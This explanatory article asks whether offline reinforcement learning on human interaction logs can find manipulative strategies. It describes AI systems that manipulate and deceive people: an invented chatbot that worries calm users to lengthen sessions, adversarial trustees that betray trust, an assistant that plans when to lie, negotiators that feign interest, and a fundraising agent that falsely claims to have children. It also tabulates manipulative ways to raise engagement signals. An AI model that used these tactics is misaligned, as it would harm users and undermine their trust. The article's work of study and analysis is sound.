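# Can offline reinforcement learning on human interaction logs discover manipulation?

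## Offline training, human logs and what counts as manipulation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward, a number its designers attach to outcomes. The system usually learns by trial and error, acting, observing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns how to act only from a log, a fixed set of recorded interactions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method attractive where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. Several of these often apply to work with people, so researchers have trained systems on records of patients talking to pharmacists, listeners liking or skipping songs, and players fighting battles in online games.

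When a log records people, the reward usually depends on what they did, such as staying, clicking, buying something or losing the game. A system can learn to raise this reward by serving people better, and perhaps also by changing them. The question is whether training on a log alone can produce a system that changes people in ways they would object to, and whether it could find methods of doing so that nobody in the log used.

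### What a log contains

Each log entry records the situation the system was in, the action it took, the reward that followed and the next situation, usually written as $(s, a, r, s')$. A policy is a rule that picks an action given the situation. The logging policy, often called the "behaviour policy", is whatever picked the actions in the log. It may be an older version of the system or a person, and often nobody can write down the rule it followed.

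Three published systems fill the slots very differently. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a medical chat system at Alibaba on real dialogues between pharmacists and patients, and later deployed it in a live service. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a music recommender on a large public dataset of listening sessions. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) used about 475,000 battles that people had fought on a gaming website.

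| Slot | Pharmacy chat | Music recommender | Pokémon battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The conversation so far | The listener's past tracks and reactions | What the player sees this turn, plus a memory of earlier turns |
| Action | The next question, or a decision to stop | The next track | One of nine choices: four moves, five switches |
| Reward | Absent from the log; inferred from what the pharmacist went on to find out | 1 for a like, plus a tenth of the share of the track heard | Mostly win or loss, with a little for damage dealt and health recovered |
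| Next situation | The conversation with the patient's reply added | The history with the track and the reaction added | The battle after both players have chosen |
| Logging policy | Pharmacists | An earlier recommender, known only by estimate | Human players of all levels |

### An invented chat log

In a simple, made-up log from a chat service, the reward is how many more minutes a user stays. A user is either calm or worried.

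| User at the start | What the system did | Sessions | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Answered plainly | 9,600 | 5 minutes |
| Calm | Raised a worry | 400 | 200 users left after 4 minutes; 200 became worried, and the system referred all of them to a friend (6 minutes) |
| Worried | Reassured at length | 900 | 20 minutes |
| Worried | Referred to a friend | 100 | 6 minutes |

Each of the 200 sessions in which a calm user became worried has two entries. The entry for raising the worry has no minutes, and the entry for the referral has all six minutes. The system never raises a worry and then reassures at length in the same session.

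Raising a worry therefore yielded 4 minutes half the time and 6 minutes the other half, for an average of 5, the same as a plain answer. An analyst who compared average session lengths would find no reason to prefer either response.

### From records to values

Many offline methods work by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a situation is the estimated total reward from that point on, if the system takes the action now and acts well afterwards. The Bellman update is the sum that produces these estimates:

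$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

An action's value is the reward it brought plus the value of the best action available in the situation it led to. The algorithm goes through the log many times, averaging over entries that share a situation and an action. Each pass carries the value of later steps back to the steps before them.

In the invented log, three of the four values need no calculation because the session ends there: 5 for a plain answer to a calm user, 20 for reassuring a worried one, and 6 for referring a worried one. Raising a worry leads to the worried state half the time instead of ending the session, so its value depends on the value of that state. Its average in the log is 5 because the logging policy always made a referral at that point. But the $\max$ in the formula takes the best known action for a worried user, whichever session it comes from. Joining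 steps from different sessions in this way is called stitching.

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Matveev and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a like ten tracks later counts for about 35 per cent of a like now. Grigsby and colleagues mostly used 0.999, so a win a hundred turns away counts for about 90 per cent of a win now. The invented log has no discount.

### The person is part of the environment

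The tuple includes the human's behaviour in the step from one situation to the next, not as a separate element. Wei and colleagues treat the patient's replies as the unknown dynamics of the environment, and Grigsby and colleagues do the same with the opponent's choices. For the algorithm, a calm user and a worried user are two different situations, like two positions on a game board. If worried users bring in more reward, the sum above gives a higher value to an action that turns calm users into worried ones, even though the algorithm has no concept of worry.

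Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) make this explicit in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used records of pairs of people playing a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and modeled the human partner as having a hidden strategy that changes in response to what the other player does. In their example, an agent keeps blocking the way to the onions until the partner gives up on onions and cooks with tomatoes for the rest of the game. The agent has changed the partner's plan, and the change lasts after the blocking stops.

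Whether such a change can increase the total reward depends partly on how far ahead the training counts rewards. Many recommenders use a contextual bandit, which treats every recommendation as a one-step problem and assumes, as Matveev and colleagues note, that the next listener does not depend on the last recommendation. Such a system can still learn to favour whatever gets a like at once, including clickbait, but its training does not reward it for turning someone into a different kind of listener. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a recommender cannot get a user addicted in a single step, while one that optimises over many steps could try.

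Whether offline training discovers manipulation also depends on what the reward measures. Wei and colleagues score each question by whether it aims at information that the pharmacist went on to collect, and each decision to stop by whether the pharmacist had stopped there too. The patient's reaction to the new question doesn't affect the score, so a question that frightened patients into talking longer would score no higher for doing so. By contrast, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), uses a dialogue example in which a shop's chatbot gives information specifically to change what a visitor does, by persuading them to buy.

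### Imitation, online training and reward models

Imitation learning also trains on a fixed log, but it ignores the reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the action that the log shows for each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, notes that this assumes an expert produced the log, whereas offline reinforcement learning can also use logs of mediocre behaviour. In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Sergey Levine explains that imitation copies behaviour, while offline reinforcement learning predicts the reward from each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction.

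Grigsby and colleagues ran both methods on the same human battles, and the policies trained with reward clearly beat the pure imitators of the same design. Trained on the human records alone, their largest reward-trained policy had an estimated 41 to 58 per cent chance of beating a random opponent, depending on the edition of the game. Adding artificial battles between copies of the system later raised this to between 64 and 80 per cent. The two methods are more similar than they sound, though. One of the reward-trained variants is cloning with a filter, which copies a recorded move only where its estimated value is above average.

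A cloned policy can also make a mistake that leads to a situation the log does not cover, where further mistakes are likely. Levine and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the interaction. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step and 20 steps, the part of their bound that grows with length comes to 4 mistakes, against 0.2 for a learner that can collect corrections in the situations its own actions lead to. The difference between the situations and actions in the log and those the new policy produces is called distribution shift.

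Online training lets the system act on live people and learn from their reactions, so it can discover by chance a tactic that no log contains and quickly find out whether it works. Offline training can't test tactics this way, so it has to estimate from the log what an untried course of action would achieve. Levine and colleagues note that if the log doesn't include high-reward situations, the algorithm may have no way to find them.

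An algorithm's name does not establish whether a system was trained offline. "Off-policy" methods learn from data that another policy produced, but many of them also gather new data during training. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of systems that operate computer screens, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify methods by whether training interacts with the environment. By that standard, direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses, is offline when the pairs are fixed in advance. They also call offline training a safety barrier because it prevents an untrained agent from deleting someone's files. When a system interacts with people, offline training protects those it would otherwise have experimented on, but not those who encounter the finished policy.

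A common mixed case uses logged human feedback to score newly generated responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers labelled responses from a live chat service by whether the user had given a "love" reaction. They used these labels to train a reward model, which estimates how likely a new response is to get one, and then trained a language model to score well on that estimate, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. No user takes part in this last step. The language model writes new responses, possibly unlike any in the log, and the reward model scores them. This allows more novelty than learning from recorded tuples does, but the reward is based on a predicted human reaction rather than a real one. The love score also rates one response at a time, so a reply that upset users in order to win their gratitude three turns later would get no credit for that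 gratitude.

### Four elements of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues reviewed the philosophical and technical literature and found that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They did not settle on one definition. In practice, each element helps in analysing a log only to the extent that the log contains evidence of it.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises its reward or lowers its error in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking for a path from the system's actions through the person's state to the reward. A log can provide more evidence about this element than about the others. In the invented log, sessions with worried users are long, and one action is followed by worry. The action may not have caused the worry, because a confounder,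 something missing from the log, may have affected both. Even where an incentive exists, training with too little data or a weak algorithm may never produce a system that acts on it.

In their sense, a system has intent when its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. This doesn't require an inner life. The intent criterion is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. A log can at most show such a pattern in the logging policy, not the intent of a policy that does not exist yet.

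Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure from logs, which seldom record what people understood. Asking people is also unreliable, because they tend to agree when someone suggests that a system has influenced them.

Carroll and colleagues discuss one account of harm, on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. The log records how many minutes the person spent using the system, but not their welfare or what would have happened if the system had done something else.

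An auditor with full transcripts can look for manipulative wording, but Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, give a reason not to rely heavily on how often it appears. They distinguish process harm, the damage done by bypassing a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, a change in belief or behaviour that is bad for the person. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, they counted manipulative cues in a model's messages and measured how far people's beliefs and choices moved, compared with people who had only read information cards. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether the model succeeded in changing beliefs and choices. A log from a deployed service also normally lacks a comparison group.

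### A working definition

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest argument that leaves people endorsing their new beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly requires covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. A more useful definition for judging a policy learned from logs is influence that the system is rewarded for, that works without the person's understanding, and that the person would object to if they understood it.

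In this definition, "rewarded for" covers incentive and part of intent. Carroll and colleagues point out that if intent is left out altogether, a system that did something covert and harmful once, while exploring at random, would count as a manipulator. This is less of a problem here, because a policy trained offline is typically deployed without random exploration, and it will repeat what training has reinforced. The reward has to include a lower training error, or a clone that faithfully reproduces a con artist's chats would fall outside the definition.

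"Without the person's understanding" refers to how the influence works, so the objective need not be hidden. Suppose the chat service states in its terms that it tries to maximise minutes of use. Even though the objective is public, a user whom the system has made anxious still has no idea why the conversation turned dark. People who understand the influence and agree to it have been persuaded, while those who understand and do not agree, but have no acceptable alternative, have been coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation on average but misleads in some cases, which is one reason not to use it as the only test.

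The last condition replaces harm with the person's own judgment of the influence. An auditor using it does not need a theory of welfare, and does not count covert nudges as manipulation if people would be content with them on learning of them. Its weakness is that influence can change the person's judgment. Someone who has been made dependent on reassurance over a year may say they are glad of it. The judgment that counts should therefore be the one the person would have given beforehand. A service can collect some of these judgments in advance, and Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month.

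### Coaching

The same sum of rewards that favours manipulation also favours good teaching. A system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and Carroll and colleagues remark that it would be useless without that incentive. Levine imagines a tutor who is rewarded for the pupil's later exam result and gently deceives the pupil into thinking the lesson is more interesting than it is. In the cooking game of Hong and colleagues, an agent may put a plate down next to its partner because people tend to pick up nearby plates, and the partner need not notice the influence. But both players want the soup delivered, and most partners would presumably not mind if the tactic were explained to them.

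So the algorithm cannot distinguish the cases. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes them by whose interests the influence serves, what the user understands, and whether the choice remains the user's own. It adds that current frameworks do not reliably separate support from manipulation. The working definition at least suggests a test, which is to write out the explanation and imagine reading it to the user. Many people would accept "You arrived worried, so the system spent twenty minutes calming you down", although some would rather have heard about the friend. Not many would accept "You arrived calm, and the system worried you so that you would stay to be calmed down". Opponents in a Pokémon battle routinely mislead each other about their teams, but this passes the test because someone who has chosen to play that game has little ground for complaint.

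### Copying, choosing more often, composing

Carroll and colleagues say a system can learn manipulation that no designer intended, either by imitating data that contains it or by optimising human feedback. A policy cloned from the invented log learns it by imitation. It raises a worry with 4 per cent of calm users because the logging policy did, and its training does not favour a higher rate.

Optimisation can, among other things, use a recorded tactic more often. Worried users got long reassurance in 90 per cent of the sessions they began, and a policy that compares 20 minutes with 6 will give it to all of them. Levine describes a benign version in which a technical support system copies the friendly expert for angry customers and the knowledgeable one for hard problems. The same selection would spread a sales trick that one agent in fifty used. A careful reader could still find that trick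 in the log.

Optimisation can also combine recorded behaviours into a tactic that appears nowhere in the logs. None of the 11,000 invented sessions contains a case of worrying a user and then reassuring them at length, although each step appears separately.

Even a clone can put the two halves together by accident if the situation slot holds only the word "worried" and not the conversation that led there. The log then contains 1,200 entries for worried users, 900 of them with reassurance, so the clone reassures three in four worried users, including those it has just worried itself. The full sequence therefore occurs in 1.5 per cent of calm sessions (4 per cent, times a half, times three quarters). With the whole conversation in the slot, a perfect clone would never produce it. The clone's 1.5 per cent would stay the same if the system were rewarded for short sessions instead of long ones.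 A policy that had composed the sequence because of its estimated value would use it on every calm user while long sessions were rewarded, and drop it after retraining on a reward for short ones. The element of intent was meant to capture this difference between incidental and systematic behaviour.

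## Check whether the log holds the parts of a manipulative strategy

Offline training can produce a strategy that no recorded session contains, as long as the log contains each of its steps. In the invented chat log, the steps are raising a worry and reassuring the user at length, and no session contains both. Whether the algorithm combines them depends on how it calculates values and how the log describes a worried user.

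### How the update joins two sessions

Raising a worry and answering plainly have the same average session length, 5 minutes. The Bellman update works on single log entries instead of whole sessions. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, and each pass through the log uses the estimates from the previous pass.

| | Calm: answer plainly | Calm: raise a worry | Worried: reassure | Worried: refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
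| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| After pass 2 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 6 |

After the first pass, raising a worry looks like the worst choice of all. Half of its entries carry 4 minutes. The other half carry no minutes and lead to a worried user, whose value still stood at zero. By the second pass, the estimates include the 900 users who arrived worried and stayed 20 minutes for reassurance, so the sum becomes

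$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times \max(20, 6) = 12$$

A third pass does not change the values. The resulting policy raises a worry with every calm user and reassures every worried one. If the estimates held, the total for the 11,000 sessions would rise from 68,600 minutes to 140,000. Of the extra minutes, 1,400 would come from reassuring the 100 users who arrived worried and got a referral, and the other 70,000 from worrying calm users and then reassuring them. The estimates may not hold, because a user whom the system has worried may not behave like one who arrived worried.

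The algorithm would still favor raising a worry if it used the average outcome for worried users instead of the maximum. The log has 1,200 entries for worried users, 900 worth 20 minutes and 300 worth 6, so the average is 16.5 minutes. Raising a worry would then have a value of 10.25, still about twice that of a plain answer. The algorithm joins parts of different sessions because its update estimates the value of the next situation from all the sessions that passed through it, rather than following each session to its own end.

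Filtering complete sessions by their results does not combine steps from different sessions. An engineer might clone only the longest 2 per cent of the sessions that began with a calm user, which are the 200 in which the user became worried and got a referral. The clone would then raise a worry with every calm user and refer the ones who became worried. Sessions would not get longer on average, because the filter has discarded the 200 sessions in which the user left. This is bad behaviour, but an auditor could find every step of it in a single logged session.

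Levine gives a friendlier example of stitching. A support expert puts an angry customer in a good mood by asking about their day, but then gets the technical answer wrong. In a different conversation, a customer in a good mood stays patient through a long repair. An algorithm that recognises the mood can learn to improve it first and then start the long repair, and so solve problems that no expert in the log solved. The failed conversation is useful because it put the customer in a good mood. For the same reason, an auditor who reads only the most successful sessions can miss half of a manipulative strategy. The invented sessions in which the system raised a worry lasted 4 or 6 minutes, lengths that would not attract attention.

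### What counts as the same situation

The estimate of 12 assumes that the log uses one label, "worried", for everyone who is worried. If the engineers had stored "worried on arrival" and "made worried" as different situations, the log would contain only one action for users whom the system made worried, a referral worth 6 minutes, and the estimate for raising a worry would fall back to 5. An algorithm that keeps a separate table entry for each situation would never join the two steps, however often it went through the log.

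Large systems do not keep such a table. A neural network estimates values from features of the situation, so it will give some value to reassuring a user whom the system made worried, even though the log contains no such case. Call that value $v$. Raising a worry is then worth

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times v$$

minutes, which beats a plain answer as soon as $v$ exceeds 6. The 900 nearest entries all point to 20. A network that treated the two kinds of worry as only loosely alike could easily pass 6, unless the algorithm deliberately marked down actions it had not seen in that situation.

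Few conversations in real chat logs are identical, so nearly every join relies on this sort of generalisation. Levine thinks language models make it plausible, because a model that predicts what people type probably has some internal representation of things like a customer's mood. Levine also warns that speakers leave much of what matters in a conversation unsaid, and that nobody yet knows how well existing algorithms handle that at scale. A model that recognises moods well will be a better support agent, but it will also be better at connecting a step that produces a mood with a step that exploits it.

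A log holds the parts of a manipulative strategy when an action changes a person's condition in some entries, people in that condition bring in more reward in other entries, and the stored descriptions of that condition look alike in both sets. Neither kind of entry has to involve manipulation.

### A plate on the counter

Hong and colleagues tested stitching with human partners in a cooking game. Two players share a small kitchen, where they cook three onions or tomatoes into a soup, plate it and deliver it, as many times as they can before time runs out. The researchers recorded 25 games between people, each 1,200 steps long. In 20 games, both players followed the ordinary rules. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the partner knowing. The partner could not predict what that player would do, and the pair got in each other's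 way, which gave the log more variety.

The researchers then changed the goal without collecting any new games. In one kitchen, a soup now counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. Since the log shows what happened at each step, they could recalculate the rewards for the new goal. A company can do the same with its own records, even if it collected them for a different purpose.

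The agent learned through conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions the log seldom shows. Ten people then played with it and with three alternatives, for 30 games of 400 steps for each method in each kitchen. One alternative was trained to imitate the whole log, and another to imitate only the ten highest-scoring games. The third, Fictitious Co-Play, had an unfair advantage because it trains against a population of artificial players in a simulator of the kitchen. The agent trained offline with reward scored higher than all three. Its lead was larger under the changed goals, which the people in the log had not pursued.

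In one example game in the kitchen where the partner should deliver, the agent puts a plate on the counter near its partner and goes to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner, who is carrying an onion, drops it and plates the soup. The researchers checked the log and found that no player had done what the agent did. They did find parts of the strategy, such as players who picked up a plate by mistake and then put it down on a counter. According to them, the rest comes from other games, in which players pick up a plate because it happens to be next to them.

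The way the log described the kitchen probably helped. It described each situation with 64 numbers that the researchers had chosen by hand, mostly the agent's position relative to its partner and to the nearest plate, pot, ingredient and serving point. A plate on a counter looks the same in these numbers whether somebody left it there by accident or as bait. Such a compact description makes it easier to join steps from different sessions. Hong and colleagues chose it because they had few games to learn from, and anyone with a small log will have the same reason to choose one.

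The experiment is good evidence that offline training can find a way of influencing people that is missing from the log, but weaker evidence about how readily this happens. The five extra games were included to produce unusual behaviour, and a player who keeps putting things on counters supplies the first half of a handover, which is useful data for learning to pass. The experiment does not separate the effect of these games from that of the 20 ordinary ones. Hong and colleagues also report that pairs earned far more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, and interpret this as improving coordination. Some of that rise would occur with any partner, because players have to cook a soup before they can deliver it.

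The influence was also cooperative, and most partners would probably not mind it. But the agent exploited a habit to steer people towards a version of the goal that they did not have in mind, and the calculation would work the same way if the habit were harmful.

### Blocking the onions

In the plate experiment, the agent influenced single actions. Hong and colleagues ran another experiment to see whether an agent could change a partner's plan and notice when the plan had changed. They used kitchens in which players can block each other's path, and soups made only with tomatoes again counted double. For each kitchen, they recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps. One player knew about the tomato bonus, and the other knew only that some information was missing. They say this encouraged the informed player to try out ways of influencing the other. The experiment therefore shows how well a policy can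 learn to use attempts at influence that are already in the log, but not whether it can invent them.

A partner's plan does not appear in the log, so the agent has to infer it. A small network called an encoder reads the previous four situations and turns them into eight numbers, $z$, which stand for the plan. Nobody labels the plans. The encoder $f$ learns together with a decoder $d$, which tries to predict the next situation, by maximising

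$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(s' \mid s, a, z)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\right]$$

where $h$ is the recent history. The left-hand term rewards values of $z$ that help to predict what happens next. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving far from $p_0$, the estimate made one step earlier, which stops the inferred plan from jumping about. In practice the researchers simplified the task and had the decoder predict only the partner's next move.

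The Q-value then depends on $z$ as well as on the situation and the action. Standing in front of the onions can have a high value when the partner seems to be heading for them and a low value otherwise. In an example game, the agent blocks the way until the partner turns to the tomatoes, then returns to its own cooking.

With human partners, the agent with a separate encoder for recent history did much better than a clone or an agent that learned from the current situation alone. It scored noticeably higher than an agent that received the same history without a separate encoder. It also outperformed an adapted version of LILI, an earlier method for modelling other players that assumes they change their behaviour only between games. A log that records only people's actions can therefore support influence on their plans, provided that the policy can use some history.

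Higher scores might only mean that the agent was a better cook. To check this, Hong and colleagues paired all the agents with a scripted partner that always picks up onions, whatever the agent does. Every method then scored about the same. The agent's advantage must therefore come from something that human partners do and the script does not. Hong and colleagues conclude that people changed their behaviour because of the agent.

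This control is simple and unusually informative, but it can't show whether the agent benefits from influencing people or only from adapting to them. People vary and change their minds, and an agent that infers their plans can adapt without influencing them. A script that never varies removes both benefits. A partner that switched between onions and tomatoes on a fixed timetable would separate the two, because the agent could adapt to it but not influence it.

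Nobody has shown an agent discovering a new tactic and using it to change someone's plan permanently. Hong and colleagues leave open whether an agent could do this and whether their findings extend to more realistic settings such as dialogue.

### Adversaries trained on ordinary choices

Researchers have also trained policies to act against the interests of the people they influence. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, recorded people doing simple tasks under ordinary conditions and fitted a neural network to predict a person's next choice from the earlier ones. They froze this network, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it, and only then tested the adversary on real people. The training was offline in that the adversary did not interact with real people, although it learned by interacting with a simulated person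 rather than by estimating values directly from the log.

One task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and passes some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. The log came from 232 people who played against random repayments. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a trustee to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 new people. The trained trustee returned a lot in the early rounds, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

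The log contained the parts of this betrayal, because people tended to invest more after a generous repayment, but nobody in it had practised the whole strategy. Five possible repayments in each of ten rounds allow nearly 10 million schedules, so 232 random games contain almost none of them. The researchers also trained a second trustee on the same log, rewarding it for making the two players' earnings as equal as possible. That trustee also built up trust early, then used it to share the gains.

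In another task, people chose repeatedly between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice carried a reward. The adversary was trained to make people prefer one square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over 100 trials. It assigned rewards to the other square mainly when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen. People picked the favoured square 70 per cent of the time. An adversary trained without human data, against a standard learning algorithm, achieved only 58 per cent when tested on the network fitted to people. A later analysis, *Attractor Inversion*, fits a much smaller model to this kind of data and traces the effect to how people's choices settle after unrewarded trials.

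The third adversary influenced people without observing them. People had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one, and the adversary controlled only when the rare signals appeared. It raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials. The effect was small, but it shows that an influence tactic does not need to be tailored to the individual.

These tasks give the adversary only a few actions, and the logs came from experiments in which researchers controlled the rewards. A company's log is messier and seldom contains anything as informative as random repayments. Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that an adversary tends to push people into situations that are rare in ordinary play, where the network's predictions are poor. Even so, most of the adversary's effect carried over to people in the square-choosing task, where it reached 76 per cent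 against the network and 70 per cent against people.

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on groups. In each group, three people answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. After each question, they divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. After that, a planner used a model of how the players' trust would change to decide in each round whether the assistant should lie. It weighed the damage a lie would do against the resulting loss of trust.

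The study covered 25 teams. A planner with a model learned from data lowered team scores significantly. A planner with a simpler model from the psychology literature had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. People came to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done significant harm, according to the researchers. The planner chose when to lie, but the researchers rewarded it directly for harm and wrote the rule for how to lie, which was to side with the team's best player whenever that player was wrong.

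### Bargaining, evacuation and donations

Conversation gives a policy far more actions to choose from. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls. Each person valued the items differently and could not see the other's values. The researchers trained a model to imitate the people, then trained a copy further with reinforcement learning, using the original model as its bargaining partner. In some versions, the copy simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message.

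The improved models often asked for items that were worth nothing to them and later gave these up as a concession. In one example, only the hats had value for the model. It first asked for the books as well, then "settled" for the hats and got the maximum of 10 points. Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as generally honest, and nobody had programmed the tactic. But they don't report how often people in the log feigned interest like this, so the model may have composed the tactic itself or found a rare human trick and used it more.

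The results with people also show how much can go wrong between the log and the world.

| | Points per game, simulated partner | Deals reached, simulated partner | Points per game, people | Deals reached, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 88% | 4.7 | 77% |
| Reward training with simulated conversations | 8.3 | 94% | 4.6 | 57% |

The trained negotiator looked far better than the imitator when the two negotiated with each other. But people often preferred to leave with nothing rather than give in to a partner who kept repeating the same demand, and over all games with people the negotiator earned no more than the imitator did. It also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it did this because messages in the log that begin this way tend to come at the end, and hardly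 anyone goes on bargaining after them. The model wrongly applied this real pattern to messages that made counter-offers.

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows stitching in dialogue more cleanly. It trained an agent to persuade residents to leave their homes ahead of a wildfire. At each turn, the agent chooses one of several persuasion styles, modelled on different operators, and a language model writes the message in that style. Every dialogue in the training data used a single style throughout, with a reward of 1 if the resident agreed to leave. The trained agent can change style at any turn, and when it does, it produces a sequence that the log does not contain. It matches situations by a numerical summary of what the resident has recently said.

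With people playing the residents, the agent succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations. A language model with a plain prompt succeeded in 42, and one that also retrieved examples from earlier dialogues succeeded in 35. The difference of two conversations between the agent and the plain prompt could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues later revised both the agent's prompts and their simulated residents. The agent then persuaded 92 per cent of the simulated residents, compared with 78 per cent when it picked styles at random, so the learned choices seem to improve persuasion, at least in simulation. The role-players' own homes were not at risk, and they knew what the operator wanted from them, so this was persuasion rather than manipulation.

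*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addressed a different problem, logs with too few good parts. The logs held 1,017 dialogues in which one person asked another to donate up to $2 to a children's charity, and 1,053 in which one person gave another emotional support. A language model read each finished dialogue and suggested what the persuader or supporter should have said at some point. A model trained on the original dialogues wrote a new continuation from that point, and a language model estimated the reward. This made the dataset five times as large, and an agent then learned from all of it by offline reinforcement learning.

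Fifteen people tried the fundraising agents and gave this one an average of 57 cents. An agent trained to imitate the best quarter of the human dialogues got 31 cents, and one trained to imitate the best quarter of the enlarged dataset got 35. But a prompted language model with no such training got 51, and donations varied so much that the difference from 57 means little. This agent had a clear advantage only with simulated donors, who gave it 85 cents and gave every other agent 64 or less. In the support task, also with 15 people, it reduced negative feelings by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 for the best alternative.

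One of the example conversations comes close to manipulation as defined here. A person declines to hear about the charity because they have their own children to worry about. The agent replies that it has children too, that it is painful to see them suffer, and that other children are dying of cholera. The person answers that this is sad. The agent was trained to raise donations, its appeal relies on a false belief about who is speaking, and many donors would object if they found out. But a volunteer who typed something like this in the original dialogues might have been telling the truth, so an auditor looking for lies in that log would have had no reason to mark it.

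We can't tell from the example whether the agent learned the line from reward, imitation or the underlying language model, so a check of the human records may miss its source. About four-fifths of the dialogues that Hong and colleagues used for this agent were at least partly machine-written, so the human records are only a small share of what it learned from. Even without added dialogues, a language model already has a range of persuasive tactics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with British policy proposals and then discussed them with an AI or a human persuader, and the AI was more persuasive than the experts. If an agent starts from such a model, the log may only need to contain evidence that a tactic earns reward.

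## Check what the recorded reward pays for

In the invented chat log, worrying calm users pays off because the service counts only minutes. Suppose it also subtracted $c$ minutes whenever a user walked out upset, since that person may not come back. Raising a worry drives away half of the calm users after 4 minutes, so its value becomes

$$0.5 \times (4 - c) + 0.5 \times 20 = 12 - 0.5c$$

This falls below the 5 minutes of a plain answer once $c$ exceeds 14, so changing the reward removes the strategy without any change to the log or the algorithm.

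Most rewards are proxies for something a service can't observe directly, such as whether it helped the user. All the common rewards can increase for reasons the user would object to.

| Recorded signal | What it stands in for | A manipulative way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer was good | Confirm what the user already believes, true or not |
| Follow-up messages | The user is interested | Hold something back, or provoke an argument |
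| Session length | The session is useful | Make leaving feel rude, or keep a worry alive |
| Return visits | The service is worth coming back to | Encourage dependence and talk down other sources of help |
| Watch time | The viewer enjoys the videos | Shift the viewer's tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply |
| Measured belief change | The argument was convincing | Make more claims than anyone can check, including false ones |

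These are only possibilities. How well people actually reward such behaviour differs from signal to signal, and so does the quality of the evidence.

### Thumbs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of thumbs ratings. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not their own, or with actions that go against their values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than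 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

They also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were still above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had made judgments or taken actions against their own values. In the low-rated conversations, users often expressed regret, for example after sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then feeling that it wasn't really theirs.

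A policy trained on these ratings would learn to avoid only the harm that people notice before they rate. The ratings would not penalize most manipulation, because it works without the person understanding it.

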